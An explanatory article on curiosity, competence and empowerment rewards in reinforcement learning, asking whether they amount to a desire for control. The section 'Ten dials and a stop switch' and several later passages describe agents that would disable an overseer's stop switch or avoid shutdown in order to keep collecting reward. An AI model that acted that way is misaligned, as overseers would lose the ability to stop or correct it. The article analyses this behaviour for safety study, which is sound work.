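# Curiosity, Competence and Empowerment Rewards: Whether an Agent's Learning Drives Amount to a Desire for Control

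## Learning drives and the question of control

In artificial intelligence, an intrinsic reward is one that an agent computes from its own learning or abilities rather than from success at an assigned task. A programmer can reward an agent for encountering something new, for getting better at a skill, or for reaching a position from which it could bring about many different futures (called empowerment). Designers use these rewards because agents rewarded only for completing a task often never learn it. The rewards also make some people uneasy, because an agent rewarded for what it could bring about seems at first glance to want power. Some writers hold that empowerment, and perhaps the other learning drives too, builds in a wish for autonomy that designers didn't ask for.

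### How a reward shapes an agent

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error, without showing it the right actions. At each step, the agent starts in some situation (its state), takes an action and moves to a new state. A reward function written by the designer scores what happened. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019) give the usual formal description in *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

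What the agent learns is a policy, a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of each action. The best policy is rarely the one that grabs the largest reward on the next step. It maximises the sum of all the rewards to come, with later rewards counting for less, and the expected size of that sum from a state s is the value of the state:

V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

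Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and E is the average over all possible random outcomes. A reward of 1 that arrives ten steps later counts as 0.35 if γ = 0.9 and as 0.90 if γ = 0.99. As a rule of thumb, the agent's horizon, meaning how far ahead it looks, is about 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is ten for γ = 0.9 and a hundred for γ = 0.99. Some methods instead set the horizon directly as a whole number of steps.

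Reward and value often differ. A ladder in a video game may earn no points, but if it leads to a treasure, the agent learns to assign a high value to standing on it. Philosophers make the same distinction between wanting something for its own sake (a final desire) and wanting it as a means to something else (an instrumental desire).

### When the task gives too little to go on

Trial and error works well when rewards come often. The Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* became the standard example of an environment where they are rare. The player moves through rooms collecting keys and torches, and earns nothing until they pick up an object or reach an exit. An agent begins by acting more or less at random. If a reward required one particular sequence of twenty moves, with four options for each move, random play would find it about once in a trillion attempts. Until then every move scores zero,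 and the agent has nothing to learn from. Aubret and colleagues call such environments almost impossible for agents that explore only by adding randomness to their actions.

A designer can also reward intermediate steps, but hand-written rewards often contain unexpected errors, and writing them can take as much knowledge as solving the task. For example, to reward an agent for each step that brings it closer to a goal in a maze, the designer has to be able to compute the shortest path, which is the problem the agent was meant to solve. An intrinsic reward doesn't require this knowledge, because a program can compute how unfamiliar a screen is, or how wrong its own prediction was, at every step of any game.

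Researchers differ somewhat on how to distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic motivation. Aubret and colleagues look to the reason for acting. A student who does mathematics homework out of interest is intrinsically motivated, while a classmate who does it for the grade is extrinsically motivated. Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues (2026), in *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior*, define the distinction mathematically. A reward is extrinsic if it depends only on the state and the action, like the reward from sugar in the mouth, and intrinsic if it also depends on the agent's current policy. On either view, an intrinsic reward shifts as the agent changes. For example, a reward for surprise shrinks as the agent learns to predict, while the reward from sugar stays the same.

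In *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022), Aubret and colleagues sort these rewards into surprise, novelty and skill learning. Empowerment attracts the most suspicion, partly because of how the technical literature describes it. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes empowerment as driving an agent toward the states in which it has the greatest control over future outcomes. In their 2019 survey, Aubret and colleagues even suggest that it can explain an animal's will to dominate its pack and a person's wish for money or status. It would be rash to conclude much from the word "control", because its meaning in these definitions depends on the underlying quantity, mutual information.

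### Bits and mutual information

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin before it lands, or, put the other way round, what a truthful yes-or-no answer supplies when both answers were equally likely. For a quantity X that takes the value x with probability p(x), the uncertainty, or entropy, is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

and for N equally likely cases this comes to log₂ N. A fair die, with six cases, has 2.585 bits. Mutual information is the amount by which that uncertainty falls, on average, when one learns some other quantity Y:

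I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y. If a bystander truthfully announces whether the die shows an odd or an even number, three cases remain. The uncertainty falls from 2.585 bits to 1.585 bits, so the announcement carries 1 bit about the die. If the bystander talks about the weather instead, the uncertainty stays at 2.585 bits and the mutual information is zero. A friend who reports a coin toss correctly three times out of four conveys only 0.19 bits, because 0.81 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty remains.

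Mutual information is symmetric, in that X carries as much information about Y as Y does about X, so it doesn't show which causes which. A barometer reading shares information with tomorrow's storm but doesn't cause it. Mutual information measures influence only when one variable is the agent's own freely chosen actions and the other is the state that follows. Empowerment is roughly the most mutual information the agent could achieve between the two. Information gain, one of the measures of curiosity, uses the same unit for the expected fall in the agent's uncertainty about the world. An agent can have high empowerment and no expected information gain, or the reverse.

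### A brain in two parts

Learning drives matter beyond video games partly because of a conjecture that much more capable machines might work like brains. A brain-like AGI (artificial general intelligence, a machine that can learn and do intellectual work of every kind) would learn within its own lifetime, as a brain does, guided by a built-in reward function. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026), in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems* divides the human brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain by volume and includes the cortex, the hippocampus and the cerebellum. Its output is useless at first and improves only through learning. The Steering Subsystem is the rest, chiefly the hypothalamus and the brainstem. Its contents come from the genome, much as the rules in tax software come from a programmer,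 and among other functions it sends reward signals to the Learning Subsystem.

On this account, human and squirrel cortexes run roughly similar learning algorithms, and the two animals turn out so differently mainly because their brainstems steer the learning differently. In an example he calls oversimplified, Byrnes imagines a human brainstem that rewards social status and a squirrel brainstem that rewards burying nuts in the fall. The components of the reward function supply what he calls innate drives, the root cause of some things being attractive and others repellent.

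Byrnes sorts the possible contents of a Steering Subsystem into what general intelligence requires, whatever else humans have (social instincts, hunger, a fear of spiders), and anything else a programmer might add, such as a drive to increase a company's bank balance. He places curiosity, with a question mark, among the requirements, because a machine at the start of training has not yet learned that looking for new information is useful, so its reward function has to encourage it. A machine that already understands the world and is trying to invent a better solar cell will look for new information anyway, because it has learned from experience that this helps. Byrnes therefore thinks that designers could probably turn the curiosity drive off later. Other researchers give different lists of indispensable drives.

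Byrnes's account also makes it harder to judge a reward quickly. The Steering Subsystem has no direct access to the ideas with which a person thinks, such as debt, popularity or soy sauce. Explicit goals form during learning, from the rewards and everything else the learner has picked up, and Byrnes expects no one-to-one match between innate circuits and the English words for motives. Similarly, whether a programmer names a reward "empowerment" or "curiosity" does not settle whether the agent will pursue power, which has to be judged from the goals the agent develops.

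### Effectance, competence and autonomy

Psychologists had much the same argument in the middle of the twentieth century. Clark Hull's drive theory held that animals learn by repeating whatever reduces one of four bodily needs: food, water, sex and the avoidance of pain. *A History of Human Motivation Theories* (Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci, 2019) describes a series of experiments that did not fit this theory. In 1930 Nissen reported that rats would cross an electrified grid to reach an unfamiliar part of a maze. Butler's monkeys learned to solve discrimination problems when the only reward was a chance to look around. Montgomery found that rats with no unmet bodily need preferred exploring a maze to going back to their nest.

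Defenders of drive theory tried to save it in several ways. One proposal was that novelty makes animals anxious and exploring relieves the anxiety, but frightened animals explored less. Another was that animals had learned that exploring leads to food, but they explore soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn this. Byrnes makes a similar point about untrained machines. A learned taste for exploring takes time to form, so something else must explain the earliest exploration.

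In *Motivation reconsidered*, Robert White (1959) argued for an innate psychological motive alongside the bodily drives. He called it effectance, the satisfaction of producing effects and developing one's capacities, which appears in play, curiosity and exploration. Ryan and colleagues quote him as saying that such activity "satisfies an intrinsic need to deal with the environment". White's motive concerns having effects, though a quick reading could take it for a desire for control. In 1968 Richard deCharms drew attention to a further ingredient, the sense of being the origin of one's own actions.

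Edward Deci's experiments of the early 1970s suggested that a reward's effect on interest depends on how people perceive it. When people saw a reward as outside control, they afterwards spent less of their free time on an activity they had found interesting. When they saw it as a sign of competence, as they can with praise, their interest held up. Researchers have disputed whether rewards reduce interest. Two behaviourists published an analysis calling the effect largely a myth. Deci and his co-workers later found the effect across 128 studies and dismissed the earlier analysis as flawed.

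Deci and Richard Ryan built self-determination theory on this work. The theory holds that people have three innate psychological needs: competence, autonomy, and relatedness (close ties with others). *The “What” and “Why” of Goal Pursuits* (Deci and Ryan, 2000) describes competence as meeting challenges and mastering one's physical and social surroundings, and autonomy as organising one's own behaviour and avoiding outside control.

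If competence and autonomy were the same need, rewarding an agent for mastery would also make it dislike being directed. If they are separate, people have both because evolution supplied both, and a programmer could write one and leave out the other. The two do interact in people, since positive feedback strengthened interest only in those who felt responsible for having done well. But those people already had both needs, so the finding cannot show that a drive for competence alone would give a machine a wish for autonomy.

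Deci and Ryan also do not count a wish to be in control among the basic needs. They think people develop an unusually strong wish for control to compensate for needs that circumstances have thwarted. They give the example of anorexia, in which refusing to eat gives a person control over at least one part of life, and cite a 1987 comparison in which women with the diagnosis reported less sense of agency than a matched group. A correlation in one clinical group is weak evidence for such a general claim. Still, their theory does not support the idea that a drive for competence is simply a craving for control.

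Deci and Ryan's theory is more useful for clarifying concepts than for understanding machines. They define a need as something whose lack harms a person, whether or not the person pursues it. Children's play, for example, builds competence, but children do not play in order to feel competent. When a machine is given a competence reward, training maximises that reward directly, so the difference between what is needed and what is pursued may disappear.

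### What would count as a desire for control

For a machine, "desire" has to refer to something an observer could detect. Here it means a stable tendency to steer toward something, whether or not the machine feels anything. A desire for control is then a final desire to determine what happens. It persists when control serves no other goal, and the agent either gives up something else it pursues to get control or resists losing control.

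Without the requirement that the desire be final, the definition would cover almost any agent, because some control is useful for nearly any goal. A delivery robot does better when it can open doors, but that doesn't mean it wants control for its own sake. Moreno-Bote and colleagues compare two opposite accounts that can fit the same behaviour. In the standard account, an animal explores because exploring leads to more food later. In the theories they favour, the animal has a single intrinsic objective, such as keeping the widest variety of actions and states within reach, and it drinks so that it can go on moving. A thirsty animal would walk to a well under either account.

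Evidence that something is valued for itself can come from situations where it has no further use and agents still give up rewards for it. For curiosity, Moreno-Bote and colleagues report that monkeys give up rewards for information even when the information cannot change what happens to them. For control, the nearest parallel comes from experiments on choice in people. *Internal control beliefs shape positive affect and associated neural dynamics* separates two reasons why people might value having a choice: it lets them pick the better option, and it may be valuable in itself. *The intrinsic value of choice* gives evidence for the second. Participants could delegate decisions or make them personally, and they gave up rewards to keep deciding, whether they stood to win or lose. Overconfidence did not explain this, since the experimenters accounted for how accurate each person believed themselves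 to be. The participants even seemed aware of how much reward they were giving up.

*Formalizing the fundamental Faustian bargain* points to equal evidence that choice can be unwelcome, and notes that people commonly hand decisions to leaders, employers and governments in return for security. A desire for control therefore comes in degrees, and a natural measure of its strength is what an agent will give up for it.

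The definition includes persistence because habits can continue after they stop being useful. An agent trained where open doors were useful may keep preferring them for a while after they no longer are. If the preference fades with further experience, it was probably instrumental.

Control over one's surroundings is also different from freedom from other people's direction. A crane operator can move forty tonnes of steel but lifts only what a foreman orders, while someone walking alone takes no orders and changes almost nothing around them. In the sense that matters for machine safety, autonomy means directing one's own conduct without direction from others. Deci and Ryan instead use the word for acting willingly, which can include going along with someone else's decision. They cite an experiment by Iyengar and Lepper in which American participants were most motivated when they chose for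 themselves, and Asian participants when trusted members of their own group chose for them.

The delegation experiment does not separate the two kinds of control, because participants who declined to delegate kept both their influence over the outcome and their independence. For an artificial agent, the difference could determine whether people can correct it. An agent that pursues autonomy has a reason to resist an overseer from the start, whereas one that pursues only effects on its surroundings has a reason only if the overseer interferes with those effects. In practice the distinction may be less clear, since an overseer who can halt a machine can also stop it from producing the effects it pursues.

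### Three rooms and an overseer

These differences are easier to keep in mind in a small invented world with three rooms, an agent, and an overseer who can stop the agent.

| Room | What the agent finds there | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Observatory | On entry, a dial that shows one of four settings, all equally likely beforehand | Nothing |
| Workshop | A lever with two positions, which moves on 50% of tries now and on 90% after practice | The position of the lever, whenever the lever moves |
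| Hall | A space that the agent already knows completely | Its own position, among 8 that it can reach |

In the observatory, the agent can learn new things but cannot affect anything. In the hall, it has nothing left to discover, but it can bring about more different outcomes than anywhere else. In the workshop, it has an unreliable influence that practice would make dependable. A reward for information can therefore draw the agent to the observatory, a reward for empowerment to the hall, and a reward for growing competence to the workshop.

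Preferring the hall would not be enough to show a desire for control, because the agent may have an errand there. The criterion applies when the agent gives up reward elsewhere to stay in the hall even though no errand depends on it. Staying would not show a wish for autonomy either, because an agent can be fond of the hall and still halt as soon as the overseer stops it. An agent would be resisting direction itself if it hindered the overseer even when it had nothing else to lose by being stopped.

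## Rewards for information

A designer can encourage an agent to explore by rewarding it for encountering or learning something new. Researchers measure newness in four main ways: they count visits to a state, score the agent's prediction errors, train one neural network to imitate another, or compute how far an observation changes the agent's beliefs. In each case, a program adds the resulting bonus to the task's own reward. In an easy environment, the four bonuses lead an agent to much the same places, but their effects differ when part of what the agent sees is random or when it has nothing left to learn. Both situations are relevant to control, because an agent that is still collecting a bonus would lose further bonuses if a person stopped it.

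### Counting visits

When a world has few enough states to list, a program can count the visits n(s) to each state s and give the agent a bonus that shrinks as the count grows. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, give 1/n(s) and 1/√n(s) as examples from earlier work. With 1/√n(s), the bonus is 1 for the first visit to a state, 0.5 for the fourth and 0.1 for the hundredth, so the agent gets a larger bonus for going to states it has rarely visited.

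Tallies fail on camera images and game screens, where almost every frame is new and nearly every count is one. Dividing a continuous world into boxes doesn't help much. In *VIME*, Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016) consider a simulated walking robot whose states and actions together have 26 dimensions. With only ten boxes per dimension, the table would need 10²⁶ entries. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) proposes a pseudo-count instead. A model estimates how likely each screen was given earlier ones, and a program converts the change in that estimate into a count. A new screen that resembles familiar ones therefore starts with a count above zero. The paper also relates these counts mathematically to information gain.

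Visit counts don't measure knowledge directly, though, because an agent can know a place without having been there. If the agent had learned everything about the hall in the three-room world from a floor plan, a count bonus would still reward it for standing on each of the eight positions. The bonus also shrinks with each visit but never reaches zero. With the 1/√n bonus, a hundred visits to one state give a total reward of about 19, ten thousand visits give about 199, and the total has no upper limit.

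### Paying for wrong predictions

In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed using the agent's own prediction errors as its reward, according to the short history in *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021). The agent trains a model that takes the current observation and action and predicts what comes next. The further off the prediction, the larger the reward. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, use this version:

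r = ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²

Here xₜ is the observation at step t and aₜ is the action. The network φ condenses a screen into a shorter list of numbers (its features), and f is the model's prediction of that list. Prediction errors are large where the agent has little experience. Training reduces them, so the agent then gets more reward in other places.

The experimenters ran this reward in 54 environments, most of them Atari games, and removed both the game score and the signal that a game had ended. With one choice of features, the agents collected more points than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games. When curious agents controlled both paddles in *Pong*, the rallies grew so long that they broke the emulator. Some of this success comes from how games are designed. The experimenters point out that designers lead players from one new thing to the next, so an agent that seeks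 novelty also tends to make progress. In a few games, the curious agents did worse than random ones.

The agents also learned to avoid dying, although nobody rewarded them for surviving. In *Breakout*, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, running out of lives restores the wall to a pattern that the agent can already predict, while staying alive leads to patterns that it can't.

### The noisy television

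An agent rewarded for prediction error can get stuck watching random noise. Suppose a television shows one of four pictures at random every second. No model can predict the next picture, so each one carries 2 bits of surprise, and the agent would keep watching because the reward continues for as long as the television runs. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, and coin flips also cause it.

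The workshop in the three-room world contains the same trap, though it is less obvious. An unpractised agent moves the lever on half of its tries. Even after it has learned that rate, its surprise averages 1 bit per try. With practice, it moves the lever on 90% of tries, and its average surprise falls to 0.47 bits. A reward for surprise would therefore give the agent less reward as it became competent.

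Schmidhuber's remedy, also from 1991, was to reward the fall in prediction error (learning progress) instead of the error, since errors in predicting pure noise don't fall. Burda and colleagues object that such measures take a lot of computation and are hard to scale. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), Deepak Pathak and his co-workers tried a method that needed less computation. They trained the feature network on a side task, inferring the agent's action from the observations before and after it. Clouds drifting across the background don't help with that task, so the network can discard them, and the agent gets no reward for failing to predict them.

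Pathak's features do not protect a curious agent from being distracted by random noise if the agent can trigger the noise itself. For their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues built a simulated maze of nine rooms, started the agent in the room furthest from the goal, and gave it a reward of 1 for getting there. Without a curiosity bonus, the agent never reached the goal in any trial. With one, it typically learned to reach the goal every time. The experimenters then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, both with Pathak's features and with random ones, though some runs reached the goal consistently after enough training. Changing the channel is an action with a visible result, so features trained to identify the agent's actions are likely to include the television.

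*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) still lists features of this sort among the "easy workarounds" for noise. They are an easy workaround for noise that the agent can't affect, but the maze suggests that a capable agent will often face noise that it can affect, since it can create such noise wherever it goes by flipping coins or stirring paint.

### Imitating a random network

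Burda, Edwards and their co-workers on random network distillation took the randomness out of the prediction problem. Two networks look at the same screen x. One, the target f, receives random weights at the start and never changes. The other, the predictor f̂, trains to reproduce the target's output on the screens that the agent visits. The bonus is its remaining error:

i = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The target always gives the same output for the same screen, so the predictor can learn it. When a coin is tossed, heads and tails both soon become familiar, and the bonus fades even though the next toss remains unpredictable. A good enough learner might copy the target even on screens the agent has never seen, which would cancel the bonus too early. The researchers tested this with images of handwritten digits. The predictor's error on one digit fell as they added more examples of it to the training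 set, so ordinary training didn't teach it to copy the target everywhere.

In 2018 this was, to its inventors' knowledge, the first method to beat the average human score on *Montezuma's Revenge* without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. Burda and colleagues report these average scores:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Random network distillation | 8,152 |
| Average human | 4,753 |
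| Best earlier result in the comparison | 3,700 |
| Same learning algorithm, no bonus | 2,497 |
| Bonus for errors in predicting the next screen | 400 |

The bonus based on predicting the next screen did worse than no bonus. When the researchers watched that agent play, they saw it going back and forth between two rooms. The emulator sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, which stops agents from memorising a fixed sequence of moves. Because of these repeats, an agent close to a doorway could never tell which room the next screen would show. The doorway therefore had the same effect as a television showing random images, although nobody had put one in the game.

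Random network distillation scored −3 on *Pitfall!*, where the average person scores 6,464. To finish the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent has to save two keys for the last two doors and skip doors that would give an immediate reward, and the agent rarely stumbled on this strategy. Once it had collected the points it could reliably get, it also kept interacting with dangerous objects, jumping back and forth over a moving skull and slipping between laser gates. A novelty reward doesn't separate rare states that are harmless from rare states that are deadly, and the researchers suggest that the bonus stays high in these dangerous moments because they are hard to reach and the agent has seen few of them.

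### Information gain

The most principled measure asks how much the agent has learned. In VIME, short for Variational Information Maximizing Exploration, the agent keeps a probability distribution over possible models of the world, written Θ, and updates it after every step. The expected information gain of an action is the mutual information between Θ and the state that follows:

I(Sₜ₊₁; Θ | ξₜ, aₜ) = H(Θ | ξₜ, aₜ) − H(Θ | Sₜ₊₁, ξₜ, aₜ)

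Here ξₜ is everything the agent has seen and done so far, and Sₜ₊₁ is the next state. After each step, the program rewards the agent for the actual change in its beliefs, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old distribution to the new one. The divergence is zero if the beliefs don't change and grows the more they change. A constant η sets how much this reward counts relative to the task reward.

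Reading the observatory's dial takes the agent from 2 bits of uncertainty to none, so the reward for that visit is 2 bits, while the reward for visiting the familiar hall is 0. An agent that knows its lever works half the time also gets 0 for pulling it, even though the outcome carries 1 bit of surprise. If it thought the lever's success rate was equally likely to be 50% or 90%, it could expect a reward of 0.15 bits from the first pull. The noisy television gives no reward once the agent knows that the four pictures are equally likely.

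The drawback is that nobody can compute the exact update for a large neural network, so Houthooft and colleagues approximate it by storing a mean and a spread for each weight. They tested this method, VIME, on simulated control problems with very rare rewards, such as getting a car out of a valley. Agents that explored by adding random noise to their actions almost never reached the goal, and VIME did significantly better.

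*Merits of Curiosity* (Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2025) compared six intrinsic rewards on equal terms in simulation. Each agent sought one of the rewards in generated mazes, most of which had 100 states. Agents that sought surprise tended to stay in a room with random transitions after they had learned enough about it. Seeking information gain was, with few exceptions, best for finding every state and for building an accurate model. Seeking novelty, meaning rarely visited states, was best for spreading visits evenly. An equal mixture of information gain and novelty came close to the best result on all three criteria across 135 kinds of environment.

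The ranking depended on layout. In mazes where many one-way passages led back to the same room, novelty seekers discovered states faster, because information seekers tried every passage and kept landing in that room. These agents also used exact tables of small worlds, so the results are weak evidence of how well the neural-network approximations would do.

### A reward that can run out

Information gain has a property that the other three bonuses lack. Add up the expected gains over a whole life. Each step contributes the uncertainty before it minus the uncertainty after it, and the uncertainty after one step is the uncertainty before the next. Everything cancels except the two ends:

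total expected gain = H(Θ) − H(Θ | everything seen) ≤ H(Θ)

The inequality holds because the remaining uncertainty can't be negative, at least when the possible models can be listed one by one. An agent can't expect to collect more information than it lacked at the start. In the observatory, that limit is 2 bits, however often the agent returns.

The bound applies to averages calculated from the agent's own beliefs, so a single observation can still leave someone less certain than before, as when a doctor who is 99% sure of a diagnosis sees a test result that doesn't fit. The bound also assumes that the thing to be learned stays the same. In Belikov's example of a fair die, each throw puts the die in a new state, and looking at it yields the full 2.585 bits every time, so an agent could keep throwing and looking forever. Similarly, if somebody reset the observatory's dial at random before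 each visit, each visit would yield 2 bits.

The die doesn't refute the bound, because the agent is learning about the die's present position, not the fixed rules by which dice behave. But a designer has to know which of the two kinds of learning the reward measures. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (Kiefer, 2025) describes how agents in active inference, a theory that explains behaviour as inference, choose between courses of action partly by how much they expect to learn about hidden states. Hidden states can keep changing, so a reward for learning about them need never run out.

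Implementation details can also remove the bound. VIME divides each gain by the typical size of recent gains. If gains halved every round and a program divided each gain by the previous one, the agent would keep receiving 0.5 per round while learning almost nothing. Houthooft and colleagues expect the differences between gains to vanish once the model is fully learned. That may be right eventually, but it does little to solve the problem before then.

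The reward would have a ceiling, but the world is also so large that the agent might never come near it. A million four-way dials hold two million bits, and a machine free to act in a real laboratory or on the internet would start out ignorant of far more than that.

### Ten dials and a stop switch

Whether an information seeker wants control can be worked out in a slightly larger observatory. Put ten dials in it, each with four equally likely settings that never change, and let the agent read one dial per step. Before each look there is a 1/2 chance that the overseer stops the agent for good. The agent gets to read the first dial with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, and so on. Left alone, it expects

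2 × (1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/1,024) ≈ 2 bits

If the agent can also spend its first step disabling the stop, which always works and carries no risk, it can then read all ten dials and collect 20 bits. Disabling the stop multiplies its expected reward by ten, even though the reward has no term for power or the overseer.

An agent that looks only one step ahead won't disable the stop, because doing so yields nothing on that step, while trying to read a dial yields 1 bit on average. Looking two steps ahead reverses the choice, because disabling the stop and then reading a dial yields 2 bits, while trying to read two dials yields 1.5. If the designer uses a discount factor instead of a fixed horizon, disabling the stop at once yields more than never disabling it when γ exceeds about 0.38. Working systems use much higher values, such as the 0.99 in the experiments on random network distillation.

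The motive depends on how much the agent has left to learn:

| Dials still unread | Expected bits, stop working | Expected bits, stop disabled | Value of disabling the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.00 | 20 | 18.00 |
| 5 | 1.94 | 10 | 8.06 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent would give up almost 18 bits of information elsewhere to disable the stop when ten dials are unread, but nothing once it has read them all. It wants control here only as a means of getting information, so this isn't a desire for control in the strict sense. That may not reassure an overseer, because the agent disables the stop at the beginning, when it has most to gain, and has no reason to switch it back on after the last dial.

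For an agent rewarded for surprise, the motive doesn't fade. If the four-picture television replaces the dials and the overseer might stop the agent before each picture, the agent again expects about 2 bits altogether. With the stop disabled, it collects 2 bits per picture for as long as the machine runs. Engineers usually treat the noisy television as a waste of training time, but it also gives the agent a lasting incentive to avoid being switched off.

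Much of this depends on whether the stop is permanent. If the overseer only paused the agent and later let it carry on, the agent would read all ten dials either way, and disabling the stop would only save it time. Designers already make a similar choice for other reasons. In their work on random network distillation, Burda and colleagues describe a player attempting a risky manoeuvre to reach a secret room. If the calculation of future reward ends at "game over", the player loses everything by failing and becomes too cautious. If the calculation continues into the next game, the player loses only the time it takes to get back. Burda and colleagues let the calculation continue for the curiosity bonus because this made their agents explore more.

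Even then, an agent may have reason to avoid an ending. The *Breakout* agents faced only a restart, not a permanent stop, but still avoided it because it offered little that was new. This is evidence that a trained agent can learn self-preservation as a means to new experience. It doesn't show that an agent would disable an overseer, because none of those games contained one.

### Ideal knowledge seekers

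Theorists have also studied agents that seek information with unlimited computing power and start by treating every computable world as possible. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes two. The entropy-seeking agent, which Laurent Orseau introduced in 2011, seeks observations that it considers improbable. The information-seeking agent, which Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter introduced in 2013, seeks observations that change its beliefs about which world it is in. Noise distracts the entropy-seeking agent for the same reason that a television distracts an agent rewarded for surprise.

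*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) reports that both agents are strongly asymptotically optimal in every deterministic computable world, where there is no noise. This means the value of what they do approaches the best that an agent with the same goal could achieve. The comparison starts from the agent's current situation, so the guarantee doesn't cover damage the agent did earlier.

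These theorems are about learning and don't model an overseer. Still, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter also argue in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* that their agent avoids actions leading into inescapable traps, where it could learn nothing more. A permanent shutdown looks like such a trap, so an ideal information seeker that foresaw one would have the same reason to prevent it as the agent with ten dials.

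Mark Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent choose its own observations, in an environment that can also alter the agent's code. They argue that an agent maximising an ordinary reward signal would use the box to feed itself the highest reward, and would then behave like an agent whose only aim is to survive. A knowledge seeker would leave the box alone, because it would learn nothing from observations it had written itself. The argument assumes ideal agents that foresee these consequences, so a trained network with an approximate bonus might well use the box.

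In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Hutter (2021) studied a different danger, which affects agents that maximise an ordinary reward and are guaranteed to approach optimal behaviour in every computable world. They prove that such an agent is eventually destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1, assuming, roughly, that its true world doesn't already offer it the best conceivable reward. In some possible worlds, an action that has so far looked useless or dangerous leads to a great reward. To meet the guarantee, the agent has to keep trying such actions, and if one of them is fatal, the agent will eventually take it.

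The same reasoning applies to anything an agent can break only once. An agent that has to keep trying everything will eventually try the switch that disables its overseer, whether or not it has other information left to gather. A simple count bonus also encourages this, though less strongly, because pressing the switch for the first time takes the agent to a state it has never visited.

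## Rewards for growing competence

Competence rewards are given to an agent for achieving goals it has set itself, or for getting better at achieving them. This brings them closer than curiosity to the motive White called effectance. An agent can know exactly how a lever behaves and still fail to move it half the time. Once it knows its success rate, a reward for information gives it no reason to practise, but a competence reward does. Competence rewards also bear more directly on control, because an agent that gets better at moving things can change more of its surroundings.

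### Measuring progress

The usual signal is learning progress, which can track rising skill as well as falling prediction error. A program can estimate it from two recent averages:

progress = (success rate over the last n tries) − (success rate over the n tries before those)

If the agent in the workshop moves the lever on five of ten tries and then on nine of the next ten, its progress is 0.4. For prediction errors, the later value is subtracted from the earlier one, since a lower error is an improvement. Mastered skills and pure noise both yield no progress on average, so the agent spends its time on whatever it is currently learning.

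Over successive batches of tries, the gains and losses in success rate add up to the last rate minus the first. One goal can therefore yield a total reward of at most 1, however long the agent practises. This limit resembles the ceiling on information gain. With an endless supply of new goals, the agent's total reward would have no limit.

Many programs use the size of the change but not its direction, so that an agent also returns to a skill it is losing. But chance differences then no longer cancel out. With batches of ten tries, a lever that works 90% of the time shows an average change of 0.10, and an agent trying to make a fair coin land on heads shows 0.18, although neither success rate is changing. Longer batches shrink this error but make the program slower to detect real changes.

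### A robot on a play mat

Measuring progress is harder for a robot that does several things. If it stops trying to grip a ball and starts looking at a blank wall, its prediction errors fall at once, and a program that simply compares recent errors with earlier ones would reward the switch. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) describes a method called Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, which avoids this by comparing errors only between similar situations.

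Their program stores each situation and action with what followed. At first, all these examples belong to one region. When a region holds too many examples, the program splits it in two, choosing the split that makes the outcomes within each part as alike as possible. Each region has its own predictor and list of prediction errors. Progress in a region is the average error about fifteen tries ago minus the average error now, with each average smoothed over about 25 tries. Before acting, the program lists possible actions, finds the region each belongs to, and usually takes the action whose region has shown the most progress. The rest of the time it acts at random.

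In a simulation, a wheeled robot could make sounds that affected a toy, and it had to predict its distance from the toy. One range of pitch made the toy move randomly, another made it jump to the robot, and a third made it stop, so that the distance depended on how the robot drove. After about 250 random steps, the robot concentrated on the sounds that made the toy jump, whose effect was easy to predict, and then moved on to the sounds that made the toy stop. It rarely made the toy move randomly. Over 100 runs, robots using the method learned the effect of their own driving about 2.6 times as fast as robots acting at random.

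The researchers then put a Sony AIBO, a robot dog, on a baby's play mat with toys to bite and bash. It could turn its head, swing a leg and crouch to bite, but it couldn't walk. Three sensors detected whether it saw a toy, had something in its mouth, or had something swinging in front of it. In one run, the robot first spent a while looking around. It then bit in all directions, bashed in all directions, studied one toy, and finally bit the toy it could bite and bashed the toy it could bash.

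To check how regular this was, the researchers trained a model of the play mat on several thousand recorded actions and ran 200 simulated robots in it. The full sequence, in which looking gave way to clumsy and then well-aimed biting and bashing, appeared in 34% of runs. Every simulated robot went through a period of repeated successful biting, and 78% went through one of successful bashing. The robots were rewarded for predicting better, not for biting or bashing, but on this play mat they had to hit the toys to find out what their actions did.

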